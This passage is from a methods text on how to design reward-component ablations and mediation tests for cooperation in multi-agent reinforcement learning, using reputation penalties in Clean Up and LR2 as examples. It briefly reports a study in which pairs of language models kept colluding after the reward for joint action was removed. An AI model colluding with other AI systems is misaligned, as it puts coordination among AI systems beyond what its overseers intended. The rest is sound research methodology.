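If an experiment instead hides or blurs the information, as in the 2025 Clean Up study, the effect on the reward depends on how the code computes the reward term. If the code uses what the agent sees, hiding the information also removes the reward term. If the code uses true contributions, the penalty continues, but the agents can no longer tell when to expect it.

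What to remove depends on the claim. To test whether agents clean because lagging behind lowers their reward, the team should remove the penalty but keep the information. To test a claim about the reputation system as a whole, it should remove both.

### Size and average of the reward

Setting β to 1 in LR2 removes the reputation term, but it also makes rewards larger. In prisoner's dilemmas with T between 1.30 and 1.37, trained cooperators still had an average reputation of around 0.75 at the highest T, while defectors stayed below 0.1. With β = 0.6, these reputations mean that a cooperator keeps 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 90% of its payoff and a defector keeps at most 64%. Removing the term closes this gap, as intended, but also raises defectors' rewards by more than half.

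To control for size, the team multiplies the whole remaining reward by a positive constant, so that its typical size or spread matches the full model's. This rescaling doesn't change which policy is best. In LR2, the equivalent is to fix P at one value for everybody, say 0.75.

How much the size of the reward matters depends on the algorithm. LR2's algorithm normalises its estimates of how much better each action did than expected, which makes policy updates largely insensitive to scale. It also limits how far its predictions of future reward can move in one update, and the effect of that limit can depend on scale. Size alone therefore seems unlikely to explain a drop from 0.98 to 0.00, but an arm with rescaled rewards would be an easy way to check, and Ren and colleagues don't report one.

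Rescaling has its own side effects. Many algorithms add an entropy bonus, which rewards agents for acting unpredictably so that they keep exploring. Without normalisation, multiplying the reward by 1.5 cuts the relative weight of that bonus by a third. Rescaling also amplifies noise. No single scaling factor matches the full model throughout training, because a penalty for lagging behind shrinks as agents catch up.

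If the team is worried about changing the average reward rather than its spread, it can replace the component with a constant equal to the component's mean. When every episode has the same length, the constant adds the same total to every policy's return and changes no incentives. This would be safe in Clean Up, where training episodes always last 1,000 steps, but not in a game where agents can end the episode early. With a constant of −0.2 per step, an agent would gain 180 points by finishing at step 100 instead of step 1,000, and a positive constant would reward agents for prolonging the game. In the version of Clean Up where a beam removes players for 50 steps, a negative constant would reward players for being hit if they stop receiving it while removed.

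Even a safe constant can slow early learning. With a discount factor of 0.99, a constant of −0.2 per step lowers the long-run value of every state by about 20, and the agents' value networks have to learn that offset before their other predictions become useful. A constant also has no variance, so substituting one can't test whether the removed term's variability mattered.

### Sham removal

A sham removal keeps a term of about the same size and variability in the reward but breaks its link to behaviour. If sham populations in the running example cooperated at about 0.65, close to the full model, the penalty's link to contributions would hardly matter for cooperation. If they cooperated at about 0.30, like the ablated populations, that link would account for the penalty's effect, provided the sham hadn't disrupted learning in some other way.

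To break the link between an agent's behavior and its penalties, the shuffle has to move penalties between episodes. Shuffling them across the time steps of a single episode leaves each agent's total for that episode unchanged. An agent that cleans more is then still penalized less overall, and an algorithm that learns from long-run totals can learn from that difference. The episodes should come from about the same stage of training, since penalties are usually larger early in training.

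Shuffling across agents is worse in small groups. In the four-player public goods game, the constructed penalty takes from each player the number of tokens by which it falls short of the other three players' average. A random shuffle gives a player its own penalty back a quarter of the time, but forbidding this creates a new incentive. Each extra token that Anna contributes raises the average against which Ben is compared by a third of a token. If Ben is below that average, his penalty grows by the same amount, and if the sham gives his penalty to Anna, she loses more because she contributed. The sham then discourages the behaviour that the real penalty encouraged, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of the link.

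This would hardly matter in LR2, which has 400 agents. A team could multiply each agent's payoff by the reputation of a random agent on the far side of the grid, and the first agent's behaviour would barely affect that reputation.

For a small group, the safest way to produce sham penalties is to record the penalties in a full-model population trained from a different seed and replay them to the sham population at the same stage of training. The sham agents' behavior then cannot affect the penalties they receive.

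Breaking the link also changes the variance of the total reward, which is easy to miss. In a constructed case, the payoff from apples has a standard deviation of 3 and the penalty term has a standard deviation of 2. Agents who pick apples instead of cleaning earn more and lose more to the penalty, so the correlation between the two terms is −0.5. The variances are:

| Arm | Variance of total reward |
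|---|---|
| Full model | 9 + 4 − 6 = 7 |
| Penalty removed | 9 |
| Sham penalty | 9 + 4 = 13 |

The sham agents have the noisiest reward, and no independent sham term can bring its variance down to 7, because adding unrelated noise never reduces variance. Low cooperation in the sham arm could therefore partly reflect noise. The extra noise has probably reduced cooperation if sham populations cooperate less than those in the removal arm, which have no penalty, but probably hasn't if the two arms match at a level well above zero.

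### Exploration, learning speed and tuning

Researchers usually choose the learning rate, the amount of exploration and other settings while developing the full model, then reuse them for the ablation. This favours the full model, and the advantage can be large. Ren and colleagues varied the entropy bonus while keeping the reputation reward in place. At T = 1.30, cooperation was 0.82 when the bonus shrank gradually during training, 0.80 when it stayed fixed at 0.1, and 0.16 with no bonus. At T = 1.33, the figures were 0.55, 0.37 and 0.00. Changing an exploration setting can therefore change cooperation by more than the 0.38 attributed to a social motive in the running example.

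The weight on the component matters just as much. At T = 1.30, LR2 populations cooperated at rates of 0.98 with β = 0.5, 0.82 with β = 0.6 and 0.15 with β = 0.7. Any measured effect of the reputation reward in this game is therefore the effect at the chosen weight.

The control is to retune both arms equally, with the same ranges for the shared settings, the same number of trials and the same rule for picking a winner. The team then trains the winning settings again from new seeds, because the best result from many noisy trials is usually partly lucky. The full model has one setting that the ablated model lacks, the weight on the component, and the trials used to tune it should count toward the same total. If the claim is that agents don't cooperate without the component, the team should tune the ablated arm for cooperation, so that the experiment has a fair chance of disproving the claim.

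If each arm is retuned separately, the two may end up with different learning rates and exploration schedules. The difference between them then measures how much cooperation the team can get with the component compared with without it, rather than the effect of removing the component with all else equal. Results under the original settings and after retuning are both worth reporting. If cooperation falls by a similar amount in both, poorly fitting settings are an unlikely explanation. If it falls only under the original settings, part of the component's apparent effect came from how well it suited those settings.

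An ablated population may also learn to cooperate more slowly. In LR2 runs, cooperation dips, climbs to a peak, and then levels off or gradually declines. Two arms that follow this course at different speeds can differ a lot at step 200,000 and very little later, or the reverse. Plotting cooperation over all of training can reveal this, and the team can train both arms for, say, twice as long as the full model takes to level off. No finite run can show that a population would never have learned to cooperate, so the claim should state how long the populations were trained.

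### Terms that speed up learning without changing incentives

For one family of reward terms, theorists have proved that the term can affect learning without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced potential-based shaping, which adds

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′. Φ, the potential, can be any function that assigns a number to each state. γ is the discount factor, the number (usually just below 1) by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step of delay.

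As a constructed example, let the potential in Clean Up be higher the closer an agent stands to the river. Walking towards the river then earns a small bonus, and walking away costs about as much. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted terms add up to

γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0).

All the potentials in between cancel, because each appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The agent's policy doesn't affect the starting state s_0, and the standard definition sets the potential of a final state to zero. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, a term of any other form, except the rescaling described earlier, may make a worse policy optimal.

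Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several standard algorithms, an agent with the shaping term makes exactly the same updates as an agent without it that starts with the potential already added to its estimates of how good each state is.

With several learning agents there may be no single best policy, because each agent's best policy depends on what the others do. The usual substitute is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based terms leave the set of equilibria unchanged, however many agents receive them. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, added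 the converse, that a term of any other form may change the equilibria of some game.

But the theorem doesn't cover which equilibrium the agents reach, and Devlin and Kudenko showed how much this can vary. In their game, one agent chooses between a safe route, which pays 9, and a risky one. On the risky route both agents then pick an action, and they get 10 if the actions match and −10 if they don't. Taking the safe route is an equilibrium, and so is each way of matching. The researchers trained pairs of agents 100 times under each of four conditions:

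| Added reward | Where the agents ended up |
|---|---|
| None | Matching on the risky route 72% of the time |
| Potential that favours matching | Matching 100% of the time |
| Potential that favours mismatching | Matching 0% of the time; they took the safe route |
| Bonus for mismatching that is not potential-based | Mismatching, which is not an equilibrium of the original game |

If we treat the helpful potential as a component and ablate it, matching falls from 100% to 72%, although the term never changed what any agent had reason to do. An ablation effect of 28 percentage points can therefore come entirely from where learning started, even when every run is done properly. So a fall in cooperation doesn't by itself show that the component made cooperation worthwhile.

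Most social components change incentives. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that the multi-agent result requires a potential that depends on the state and not on the other agents' actions. As a contrast, it gives a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent receives the sum of both rewards. With LR2's weak payoffs, the sum is 2 if both cooperate, 1 if one does and 0 if neither does. Each agent does better by cooperating whatever the other does, so this is a different game. A simple check for other components is to imagine agents going round a loop of states. With a discount factor of 1, a potential-based term adds up to zero over the loop, whereas a penalty for lagging behind reduces the lagging agent's reward on every lap.

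Shaping is also useful as a control arm. The reputation penalty in the 2025 Clean Up study may mainly have helped agents discover cleaning. A team could test this by replacing the penalty with a shaping potential based on closeness to the river. If cooperation returned to 0.68, the penalty's social content would be unnecessary. If it didn't, the result would be less clear, because a badly chosen potential can steer agents away from an equilibrium they would otherwise have found.

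The guarantee requires the potential to be zero at the end of an episode. Otherwise, the agent gains by finishing in a high-potential state. With γ = 0.99, the final potential has a weight of about 0.82 after 20 steps, the length of an LR2 episode, and about 0.00004 after the 1,000 steps of Clean Up. The guarantee also requires the shaping term and the learning algorithm to use the same γ. The experiments in *SAT-MARL* (2020) mostly used 1.0 for one and 0.95 for the other. The paper reports a negligible practical effect, and adds that algorithms of the kind it used, with deep neural networks, have no proven guarantee of optimality anyway.

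### When to remove it

Most reward ablations remove the component before training. This measures the effect of having it throughout training, but doesn't show whether the component helps start cooperation, helps sustain it, or does both.

In the weak version of LR2's stag hunt, an agent whose four neighbours all cooperate earns 4 by cooperating and 3.6 by defecting, so a fully cooperative population should be able to stay cooperative without reputation. Yet the baseline populations cooperated at a rate of only 0.10. Cooperation in this game seems to be hard to start but easy to keep. In the weak prisoner's dilemma, the same agent earns 4 by cooperating and 4.4 by defecting, so learners have a constant incentive to defect once the reward term is removed, unless their neighbours' responses make up the difference.

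To separate the two contributions, a team has to remove the component from a population that already cooperates. Once training ends, the reward no longer updates the policy, so removing the component can change behavior only if the agents keep learning or can see the reward. Some agents take their last reward as an input, but removing the component then gives them an unfamiliar observation as well as a weaker incentive.

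LR2's learning rate and entropy bonus both shrink during training. If a team removed the reward term near the end and kept training, cooperation might survive only because the agents could barely learn or explore any more. The team should raise both settings again, in the comparison arm as well as the removal arm, because a higher learning rate can disrupt cooperation by itself. It can also add an arm with a change that ought to alter behaviour, such as a bonus for defecting. If the agents don't respond to that change, their continued cooperation after the removal is weak evidence that they no longer need the reward term.

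Another temporary effect comes from the value network, which has learned to predict a reward that includes the component. Just after the removal, its predictions are wrong, and so are the policy updates that rely on them. Holding the policies fixed in every arm while the value networks adjust prevents these faulty updates.

The best comparison arm is a copy of the same population. The team saves the population's complete state: the networks, the optimiser's internal state, the stored experience, the position in every schedule, the environment and the random number generator. It then continues the saved population several times, once with the component kept, once with it removed, and perhaps once with a sham. The branches share one history, so differences in how cooperation arose can't explain a difference between them. Chance still can, because the branches meet different random events once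 behaviour diverges, so it helps to repeat each branch with several new random seeds. Ten branches from one saved population give evidence about only that population, so the team counts saved populations, not branches, when it works out how many runs it needs.

Suppose the team extends the running example by branching. In the version with two stable states, 29 of the 40 full-model populations reached high cooperation, compared with 10 of 40 when the team removed the penalty before training. The team now copies each of the 29 cooperative populations and continues training with and without the penalty. Cooperation persists in 28 populations with the penalty and 25 without it. Removing the penalty before training therefore lowered the share of cooperative populations by 48 percentage points, while removing it afterwards lowered the share by 10. The penalty mostly helps cooperation to start,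 although the 10-point figure applies only to populations that had already become cooperative, and these may be unusually stable.

Comparing the two times of removal gives four broad patterns:

| Removed before training | Removed after cooperation has formed | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation fails to appear | Cooperation collapses | The component is needed both to start cooperation and to keep it going |
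| Cooperation fails to appear | Cooperation continues | The component starts cooperation, which then sustains itself |
| Cooperation appears anyway | Cooperation collapses | Agents can learn to cooperate another way, but those trained with the component came to rely on it |
| Cooperation appears anyway | Cooperation continues | The component is needed for neither |

The second pattern has occurred outside games like these. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) found that when a reward led pairs of language models to act jointly, they largely continued to do so after the reward ended.

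Removing the component partway through training can narrow down when it matters. In one LR2 run in the prisoner's dilemma, defectors spread at first, while agents were still learning to rate each other. Small clusters of cooperators survived and expanded once the ratings became accurate. Branching the run before the expansion and removing the reward term would test whether the clusters need it to grow. Branching after the expansion would test whether they need it to last. Baseline runs don't test whether large clusters can last without the term, because their populations start from a random mix and never form large clusters.

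A team can also train the population until cooperation is steady, remove the component for a fixed period while learning continues, and then restore it. If cooperation falls after the component is removed and recovers after it is restored, the pattern is much less likely to be a coincidence with some other trend in training. The team still needs a branch that keeps the component throughout, because cooperation in LR2 sometimes declines even with the reward term in place.

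If cooperation doesn't recover when the component is restored, the result is harder to interpret. The population may have settled into defection that the component can't reverse, even though it was enough to sustain cooperation before. Or the agents may explore less than they did when they first learned to cooperate. To tell these apart, the team can restore the component in two branches, one with the current exploration setting and one with the setting from the start of training. If cooperation returns only in the second, the component can still start cooperation, but only when agents explore enough.

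## Testing the path through an intermediate behaviour

Suppose an ablation has convinced the team that the reputation penalty raises cooperation, and the team now probably wants to explain how. One explanation is that the penalty leads agents to take turns at the river, which keeps the apples growing. The reward component is now the cause and a behaviour is the mediator, so in this section T = 1 means the reward contains the penalty, M is turn-taking and Y is collective return. A researcher can switch the penalty on or off in the code, but the agents produce turn-taking themselves, so this path is much harder to test.

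### The Clean Up reputation study

Hughes and colleagues (2025) make a claim of this kind. An earlier version of the paper, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021), reports the same experiments with the same test statistics, so the two count as one piece of evidence. In 2021 the researchers wrote that the reputation motive catalyses a turn-taking strategy. Their 2025 interpretation is more cautious. They describe the motive as a nudge that helps the population discover cleaning, and they don't claim that reputation necessarily explains human cooperation in the game. The figures below come from the 2025 paper.

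Each agent learns from

r = r_e − α·max(c̄ − c_self, 0) − β·max(c_self − c̄, 0),

where c_self is the agent's own recent cleaning and c̄ is the group average. Every agent has its own α, between 2.4 and 3.0, and its own β, between 0.16 and 0.20. The code multiplies an agent's cleaning score by 0.97 at each step and adds 1 if the agent cleans, so the score halves about 23 steps after the agent stops.

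In the identifiable condition, players have different colours and can see how much each of the others has recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all look the same, people see only their own cleaning score, and agents receive scores with heavy noise added. Agents compute the penalty from the scores they observe, so the noise affects their reward as well as their information.

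The researchers trained one population of 120 agents for each condition, then split each population into 24 groups of five and observed every group for seven episodes. The 120 human participants, also in 24 groups of five, played seven episodes in each condition, and half of the groups started with the anonymous condition. Human episodes lasted twice as long and used different settings for apples and pollution, so the raw scores of people and agents aren't comparable.

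| | Agents, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | People, anonymous | People, identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spent cleaning | 299 | 422 | 337 | 396 |
| Collective return | 339 | 604 | 982 | 1,227 |
| Territoriality | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Turn-taking | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Territoriality is high when players clean separate parts of the river. The turn-taking score depends on the order in which players enter the river. It is 0 if one player makes every entry and 1 if there are always at least four entries by other players between two entries by the same player.

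If five players enter equally often but in random order, the expected score is about 0.59, since the probability that exactly k other entries separate two consecutive entries by the same player is 0.2 × 0.8^k. The anonymous agents were therefore close to chance and the identifiable agents well above it, while people were close to chance in both conditions. "Turn-taking" seems a fair description of what the agents did, but an overstatement for the people. The score also rises when more players join in. Four players in random order would score 0.51, so a fifth player who starts cleaning can raise the score to 0.59 without any rotation.

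### A regression on a behaviour nobody set

Hughes and colleagues report that turn-taking mediated the relationship between identifiability and collective return. They multiplied the effect of identifiability on turn-taking by the slope of collective return on turn-taking after controlling for condition. The product is 123.6 points for agents, or 47% of the total effect of 264.8, and 70.9 points for people, or 29% of the total effect of 244.9.

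The researchers set identifiability, so the rise in the agents' turn-taking score, from 0.56 to 0.75, is a difference between conditions that they created. They didn't set turn-taking. For agents, the reported product implies a slope of about 650 points per unit of turn-taking, and that slope compares groups that happened to rotate more with groups that happened to rotate less. The 95% confidence interval for the product, 110.7 to 138.7, looks reassuringly narrow, but it covers only sampling error. Several things could produce the same slope even if rotation did nothing:

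- Groups whose members have a high α may both clean more and rotate more.
- Agents that move and aim well can get to the river and back quickly, which makes rotation easier and also leaves more time for apples.
- A group with five willing cleaners scores higher on turn-taking than a group with three, and it probably has a cleaner river too.
- Fines reduce collective return directly, and they may also drive players away from the river or towards it.
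- Causation may run backwards. When apples are plentiful, a cleaner has more reason to leave for the orchard, which gives another player a reason to take over.

A constructed example shows how large the error can be. A team trains 100 populations with the penalty and 100 without. In half of each set, the agents happen to become skilled at moving around, for reasons unrelated to the penalty. Collective return is 300, plus 100 if the reward contains the penalty, plus 200 if the agents are skilled. Turn-taking has no effect at all, but skilled populations are more likely to do it: 20 of the 50 skilled populations rotate without the penalty and all 50 rotate with it. Among the unskilled, none rotate without the penalty and 10 of 50 rotate with it. The team, which doesn't measure skill, sees this:

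| | Populations that rotate | Average return if rotating | Average return if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty removed | 20 of 100 | 500 | 375 |
| Penalty present | 60 of 100 | 567 | 400 |

The penalty raises the share of populations that take turns by 0.4. In a regression that includes the penalty, turn-taking has a slope of 150 points. The estimated indirect effect is therefore 0.4 × 150 = 60 points of the total effect of 100 points, although the true indirect effect is zero.

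The 2025 study never removed the penalty, so even a perfect analysis of its data could test only the path from identifiability through turn-taking, not the path from the penalty.

### Sequential ignorability

The regression would be valid under sequential ignorability, the earlier assumption that the mediator is as good as random given the treatment and background variables X. In symbols,

Y(t′, m) is independent of M(t), given T = t and X = x,

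for every combination of t, t′ and m. Each value of the mediator must also have some chance of occurring in each of these groups.

In the constructed example, the assumption fails because skilled populations would have earned more whether or not they rotated. If the team had measured skill and compared skilled populations only with one another, it would have found no difference between those that rotated and those that didn't. A team studying Clean Up could adjust for α in the same way, since the code draws α before training starts.

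But X can contain only variables that the treatment doesn't affect. Imai and colleagues point out that this approach can't deal with a confounder that arises after treatment, even if the researcher has measured it. Most of the likely confounders in Clean Up are of this kind, because changing the reward affects how much agents clean, how well they clean and how often they fine each other. More training runs would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias from these confounders.

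### Why a change in the mediator isn't enough

A more modest strategy is to show that the penalty increases turn-taking and treat the increase as suggestive evidence of a mechanism. Blackwell, Ma and Opacic (2024), in *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms*, call this an intermediate outcome test. They reviewed 487 empirical papers in three leading political science journals and found 161 with a quantitative test of a mechanism. Roughly 40% of those used an intermediate outcome test, and 10% used a formal mediation analysis.

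In the 2025 Clean Up study's questionnaire, for example, people rated their concern about what others thought of their cleaning on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.03 in the identifiable condition and 1.82 in the anonymous one. These ratings show that identifiability raised the concern, but they don't establish whether the concern made people clean more.

The difficulty goes deeper than a missing second link. Applied to training runs, the argument by Blackwell and colleagues is that the penalty may create turn-taking in some runs (they call such units mechanism compliers) and prevent it in others (mechanism defiers). In the remaining runs it makes no difference to turn-taking. Then

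average effect on turn-taking = share of compliers − share of defiers,

whereas

natural indirect effect = share of compliers × effect of turn-taking in compliers − share of defiers × effect of turn-taking in defiers.

Suppose the penalty creates turn-taking in 48% of runs (the compliers) and prevents it in 8% (the defiers), so turn-taking rises by 40 percentage points. If turn-taking has no effect on the return in compliers but would add 100 points to it in defiers, the penalty's indirect effect on the average return is −8 points. There can also be an indirect effect when the penalty's average effect on turn-taking is zero, because compliers and defiers may be equally common but turn-taking may change their returns by different amounts.

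A researcher who uses this test to rule out a mechanism has to assume monotonicity, which means that the treatment never moves the mediator in opposite directions for different units. Blackwell and colleagues show that the indirect effect then can't be larger in magnitude than the treatment's effect on the mediator, if the mediator and outcome are both binary. Even under monotonicity, a rise in the mediator doesn't establish that the indirect effect is positive, or that it exists.

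With people, a researcher can't observe who is a defier. In a simulation, the team can train every seed with and without the penalty and look for defiers, the seeds that produce turn-taking only without it. It will usually find some, because training is partly random. In the constructed case above, 20% of runs produce turn-taking without the penalty and 60% with it. If changing the reward makes a seed's two runs independent, 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of seeds will be defiers by chance. Monotonicity is therefore a poor default assumption for reward ablations.

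Identifiable groups were less territorial, and Hughes and colleagues conclude that territories don't explain their higher cooperation. That is reasonable as a description of how the groups organised themselves. But if territories hold a group back, for instance because nobody covers an absent cleaner's stretch, then becoming less territorial could be one of the ways these groups reached a higher return.

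### Setting the behaviour directly: the parallel design

Imai and colleagues propose four designs in which the experimenter intervenes on the mediator as well as the treatment. Their parallel design divides the units between two experiments. The experimenter sets only the treatment and records the mediator in the first, and sets both in the second.

For Clean Up, this design has six arms. The team trains populations with and without the penalty under each of three conditions, with turn-taking left free, enforced, or prevented. When turn-taking is enforced or prevented, the difference between populations with and without the penalty is the penalty's direct effect. The same difference when turn-taking is left free is the total effect, and subtracting the direct effect from it gives the indirect effect.

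The subtraction works only if imposed turn-taking has the same effect as turn-taking that agents develop themselves, an assumption Imai and colleagues call consistency. It also requires that the penalty and turn-taking don't interact in any run. An average interaction of zero isn't enough. In an example from Imai and colleagues, half the units have one pattern of effects and half have the opposite. The interactions cancel on average, but the method estimates an indirect effect of 0 when the true value is 1.

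Without the no-interaction assumption, the parallel design gives a range of possible values, which may or may not exclude zero. Imai and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated population based on a real experiment, in which a negative news story with a picture of a Latino immigrant raised both anxiety and opposition to immigration. Anxiety is the mediator. The ranges assume unlimited data:

| | Indirect effect with treatment held on | Indirect effect with treatment held off |
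|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.301 | −0.045 |
| Set the treatment only | −0.175 to 0.825 | −0.642 to 0.359 |
| Parallel design | 0.090 to 0.693 | −0.362 to 0.358 |
| Parallel encouragement design | 0.026 to 0.718 | −0.403 to 0.359 |

Setting the mediator was enough to show that the effect with treatment held on is positive, but the range is still wide.

In *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation*, Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues (2026) show that, without the assumptions, the difference between the two kinds of experiment didn't always match an indirect effect. They asked Americans to choose between hypothetical candidates for mayor, with or without information about each candidate's party. The difference between the two experiments combines the indirect effect through party with an interaction. A candidate's race had a strong indirect effect through the party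 that respondents inferred from it, whereas political experience had a large direct effect and only a small indirect one. To isolate the indirect effects, Aklin and colleagues had to add an experiment in which other respondents guessed each candidate's party. A simulation doesn't need that extra experiment because the team can log turn-taking in the arms where it doesn't intervene.

A simulation can also narrow a range to a single value in a way that experiments on people can't. Researchers can't normally observe Y(1, M(0)), the return with the penalty present and turn-taking as it would have been without it. But if a seed's turn-taking without the penalty is unrelated to its return with the penalty and imposed turn-taking, the average of Y(1, M(0)) is the average of the returns with turn-taking enforced and prevented, weighted by how often populations take turns without the penalty. For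 example, suppose populations with the penalty earn 600 when the team enforces turn-taking and 400 when the team prevents it, and 20% of populations without the penalty take turns. Then Y(1, M(0)) averages 0.2 × 600 + 0.8 × 400 = 440. If populations with the penalty earn 520 when the team leaves turn-taking alone, the indirect effect is 520 − 440 = 80 points, with no assumption about interaction between the penalty and turn-taking.

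The condition that the two are unrelated is testable, because a simulation can run the same unit under conditions that would normally exclude each other. The team runs the same seeds in the ablated arm and in the arms with the penalty and imposed turn-taking, and checks whether populations from seeds that rotated in the ablated arm earn more or less than the rest. Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, describe identifying assumptions in causal inference as untestable by their nature. That is true in studies of people, because each person can be observed under only one of the conditions.

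### Replaying a recorded schedule: the crossover design

If the seed does matter, the better choice is the crossover design described earlier, which holds the mediator at the value recorded under the other treatment. Imai and colleagues suggest an example from discrimination research. A researcher collects real résumés from Black job applicants and sends some to employers unchanged and others with only the name replaced by a typically white one. Replacing the name changes the applicant's apparent race but keeps their qualifications, the mediator, at their actual level.

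For the reputation penalty, the steps are:

1. Train a population without the penalty and record the order in which its agents enter the river.
2. Train a population with the penalty from the same seed, but make its agents enter in the recorded order.
3. Train a population with the penalty from the same seed and leave it alone.

The return in step 3 minus the return in step 2, averaged over seeds, estimates the natural indirect effect. The design gives a single value rather than a range, and interaction doesn't bias it. For this, Imai and colleagues assume consistency and no carry-over from the first round to the second, both of which need to hold only on average.

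The team has to decide when to impose the order. If it imposes the order throughout training, it learns whether turn-taking helped the population learn to cooperate. If it trains the populations first, freezes their policies and imposes it only in test episodes, it learns whether a trained population's return depends on taking turns. The answers to these two questions could differ.

The team should also record the order in which agents enter the river rather than the clock times, because pollution appears at random. An agent that went to the river at step 300 of an ablated run may have found it filthy, but the same agent may have nothing to clean at step 300 of a full-model run. The team can enforce the order by closing the river to everyone except the next agent on the list, with a time limit so that one unwilling agent can't block the others.

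The schedule must not determine the outcome by definition. If the team records how long each agent cleans and also measures cooperation as total cleaning time, imposing those times fixes the result. The team can avoid this by recording only the order in which agents clean, which leaves them free to clean a lot or a little, and by measuring collective return instead.

Closing the river may itself lower returns, whatever order the team imposes. A fourth arm can check for this by imposing an order recorded from another full-model run. If that population earns as much as the untouched one, closing the river is probably harmless. If it earns less, the team should compare the two arms with an imposed order instead, since closing the river affects both. If the team uses a population's own recorded order in the fourth arm, the agents should draw new random numbers, because in an exact repeat they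 would never find the river closed and the arm would not test the effect of closing it.

### Nudging the behaviour: encouragement designs

Fully controlling the mediator can be too heavy-handed, so the two encouragement designs use a nudge instead. In the parallel encouragement design, the experimenter randomly nudges some units towards the behaviour, some away from it and some not at all, both with and without the treatment. This requires that the nudge affects the outcome only through the mediator, and that no unit does the opposite of what the nudge encourages. The design gives a range for the effect that passes through the mediator, mainly for units that respond to the nudge, and this range is sometimes narrow enough to show whether the effect is positive or negative.

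In the crossover encouragement design, the experimenter records the mediator under one treatment, switches the treatment, and nudges a random subset of units towards the recorded value. If the mediator and outcome are both binary, this gives a single value for the effect through the mediator, but only for units that match the recorded value only if nudged.

In Clean Up, a small bonus for entering the river in turn would be a poor nudge, because it also rewards going to the river at all and so could raise cleaning without any change in rotation. A barrier that blocks, say, 30% of out-of-turn entries doesn't change the reward function and works even on agents whose policies are frozen. It can still affect returns in other ways, since a blocked agent loses time. A signal that shows whose turn it is wouldn't delay agents, but they would have to learn what it means.

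| Design | Arms in Clean Up | Main assumptions | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment only | Penalty present or absent, turn-taking logged | Sequential ignorability | A value; without the assumption, a range that includes zero when mediator and outcome are on-or-off |
| Parallel | The same two, plus each with turn-taking enforced and prevented | Consistency; no interaction in any run | A value; without the no-interaction assumption, a range that sometimes shows the sign |
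| Crossover | Penalty absent, order recorded; penalty present, recorded order imposed; penalty present, left alone | Consistency; no carry-over | A value |
| Parallel encouragement | Penalty present or absent, each with a nudge towards turn-taking, away from it, or none | The nudge works only through turn-taking; no run does the opposite | A range, sometimes with a sign, mainly for runs that respond |
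| Crossover encouragement | Turn-taking recorded, penalty switched, a random subset nudged towards the recorded level | The same, plus no carry-over | A value for runs that respond |

### Imposed turns and learned turns

Besides avoiding carry-over, simulation removes the need to hide an experiment's purpose from its subjects. When researchers manipulate a mediator in people, they have to hide what they are doing. In one experiment that Imai and colleagues discuss, every participant wore the same magnetic stimulation device so that nobody knew who was receiving the stimulation.

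Consistency is probably the weakest assumption in Clean Up. Hughes and colleagues suggest that agents learn to rotate because when one player leaves the river, apples reliably run short soon afterwards, so another learns to go and clean. If so, agents take turns by responding to what others do. A recorded schedule reproduces the order of entries but not these responses. It may give an agent its turn when the river is already clean, or shut an agent out when it has seen the need to go. Low returns under an imposed schedule could therefore be due to bad timing, even if rotation is important.

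Because runs from the same seed diverge, "agent 3" may become a skilled cleaner in the ablated run but never visit the river in the full-model run. A turn-taking order recorded in one run may therefore send the wrong agents to the river in the other. The team can reduce this problem by imposing a random order with the same turn-taking score as the recorded one. The estimate is then of the effect of the amount of turn-taking, which may be closer to the claim. Starting both runs from the same saved state also keeps the agents more alike, at least for a while.

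A team can fix the policy that produces the behaviour instead of replaying actions, so that agents still respond to one another. In *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado, 2023), two agents repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent has one policy for cooperating or defecting and another for keeping or cutting its connection to the other agent, so a researcher can hold one policy fixed while the other develops.

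The option to cut connections promoted mutual cooperation even when one agent always cooperated and was easy to exploit. It worked because agents learned ostracism, staying connected to cooperators and leaving defectors. But ostracism alone was not enough to produce cooperation. Agents first learned some cooperation, which led to ostracism, which then strengthened cooperation. The game has only two agents and is far simpler than Clean Up, but the finding matters for any test of a mediator. If turn-taking and cooperation reinforce each other during training in the same way, a causal model with a single arrow from turn-taking to cooperation is wrong, and a team needs to report when in training it measured each.

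To try this in Clean Up, a team would have to build agents with one policy for when to go to the river and another for everything else. In one arm, the team could take the timing policy from populations trained without the penalty, freeze it, and train the other policy with the penalty in place. A second arm should do the same with a timing policy from full-model populations, because a frozen policy can't adapt and that alone might reduce cooperation. The difference in return between the two arms would show how much depends on when agents go to the river. Agents in both arms could still respond to a dirty river or a departing neighbour.

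## Several mechanisms at once

The team kept the inequality penalty in the reward while testing the reputation penalty, so the ablation effect of 0.38 does not measure how much the two penalties depend on each other. Researchers studying both components usually remove them one at a time, which can mislead them in two opposite ways.

### Redundant and complementary components

Two components are redundant when either one is enough. In this constructed table of average cooperation, the penalties are almost perfectly redundant:

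| | No inequality penalty | Inequality penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No reputation penalty | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Reputation penalty | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Removing either the reputation penalty or the inequality penalty alone from the full model lowers cooperation by 0.02. A team that ablates each in turn would conclude that neither matters much. If it then removed both to simplify the reward, cooperation would drop by 0.72. This could easily happen in Clean Up, because a free rider cleans less and eats more apples than its peers, so both penalties apply to the same behaviour.

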